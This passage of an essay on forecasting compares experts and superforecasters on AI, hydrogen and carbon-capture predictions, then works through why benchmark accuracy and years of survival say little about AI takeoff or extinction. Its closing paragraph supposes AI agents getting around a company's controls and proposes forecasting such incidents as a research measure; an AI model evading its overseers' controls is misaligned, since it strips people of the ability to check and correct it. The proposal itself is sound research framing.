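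In the 2022 tournament, the experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about AI and came closer to the truth. Experts on climate technology were also more optimistic, but their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts also forecast that 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would be captured directly from the air, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

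One group of experts was right about AI and a different group was wrong about hydrogen, but both results fit the idea that specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which gives them good scores when the field is moving quickly. The AI experts may have known more than the superforecasters, or they may have had the same bias as the climate experts in a field where it happened to make forecasts more accurate.

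People who forecast rapid AI progress before it happened still deserve some credit. If one group had given the recent run of progress a 60% chance and another had given it 15%, the odds that the first group understands AI better should rise fourfold. If we had thought the two groups equally likely to be right, we should now give the first an 80% chance. This calculation treats the whole run of progress as one event. Counting each benchmark record as a separate success would bring us close to certainty, which the evidence doesn't justify.

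### Why the scores settle little about takeoff or extinction

So far, a good record on benchmarks doesn't seem to go with a particular view of the long term, which makes the record less useful. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not have a distinctive view about whether humanity would survive the century. In the 2019 survey, the dates people gave for individual milestones did not correlate significantly with their dates for HLMI.

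One reason is that people can agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued for timelines of several decades. They differ crucially on how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards HLMI. Another year of record scores could fit both their forecasts without narrowing their disagreement.

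The same is true of takeoff. A person who expects AI research to speed up explosively and one who expects it to run into a shortage of computing power may both predict that AI will manage eight-hour programming tasks in 2027. Their forecasts differ only for the period after AI starts doing much of the research itself. METR found that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, which surprised even some forecasters with short timelines. But the doubling could be part of a continuing acceleration or a single jump that then levels off, and we'd need later data to tell which.

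Extinction is harder still, because a forecaster who gives it a high probability can't collect on a correct forecast, and the absence of a catastrophe in any one year is weak evidence. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction from AI over the next 75 years at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, and that both spread the risk evenly over time. After ten years without extinction, the probability that each had given to surviving so far is:

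- the worried forecaster: 0.9^(10/75) ≈ 98.6%
- the unworried forecaster: 0.999^(10/75) ≈ 99.99%

Dividing the second by the first gives about 1.014, so ten years of survival should raise the unworried forecaster's odds of being right by just 1.4%. If the worried forecaster thinks most of the danger lies in the 2040s, the first ten years are even less informative.

Forecasts of smaller events would help more. Researchers could give probabilities for whether AI agents will get around a company's controls in a given year, how long the company will take to notice, and whether a new safeguard will prevent a repeat. People who expect AI to be hard to control should give noticeably different answers from people who don't, and researchers could check these forecasts whatever the outcome, unlike forecasts of human extinction.
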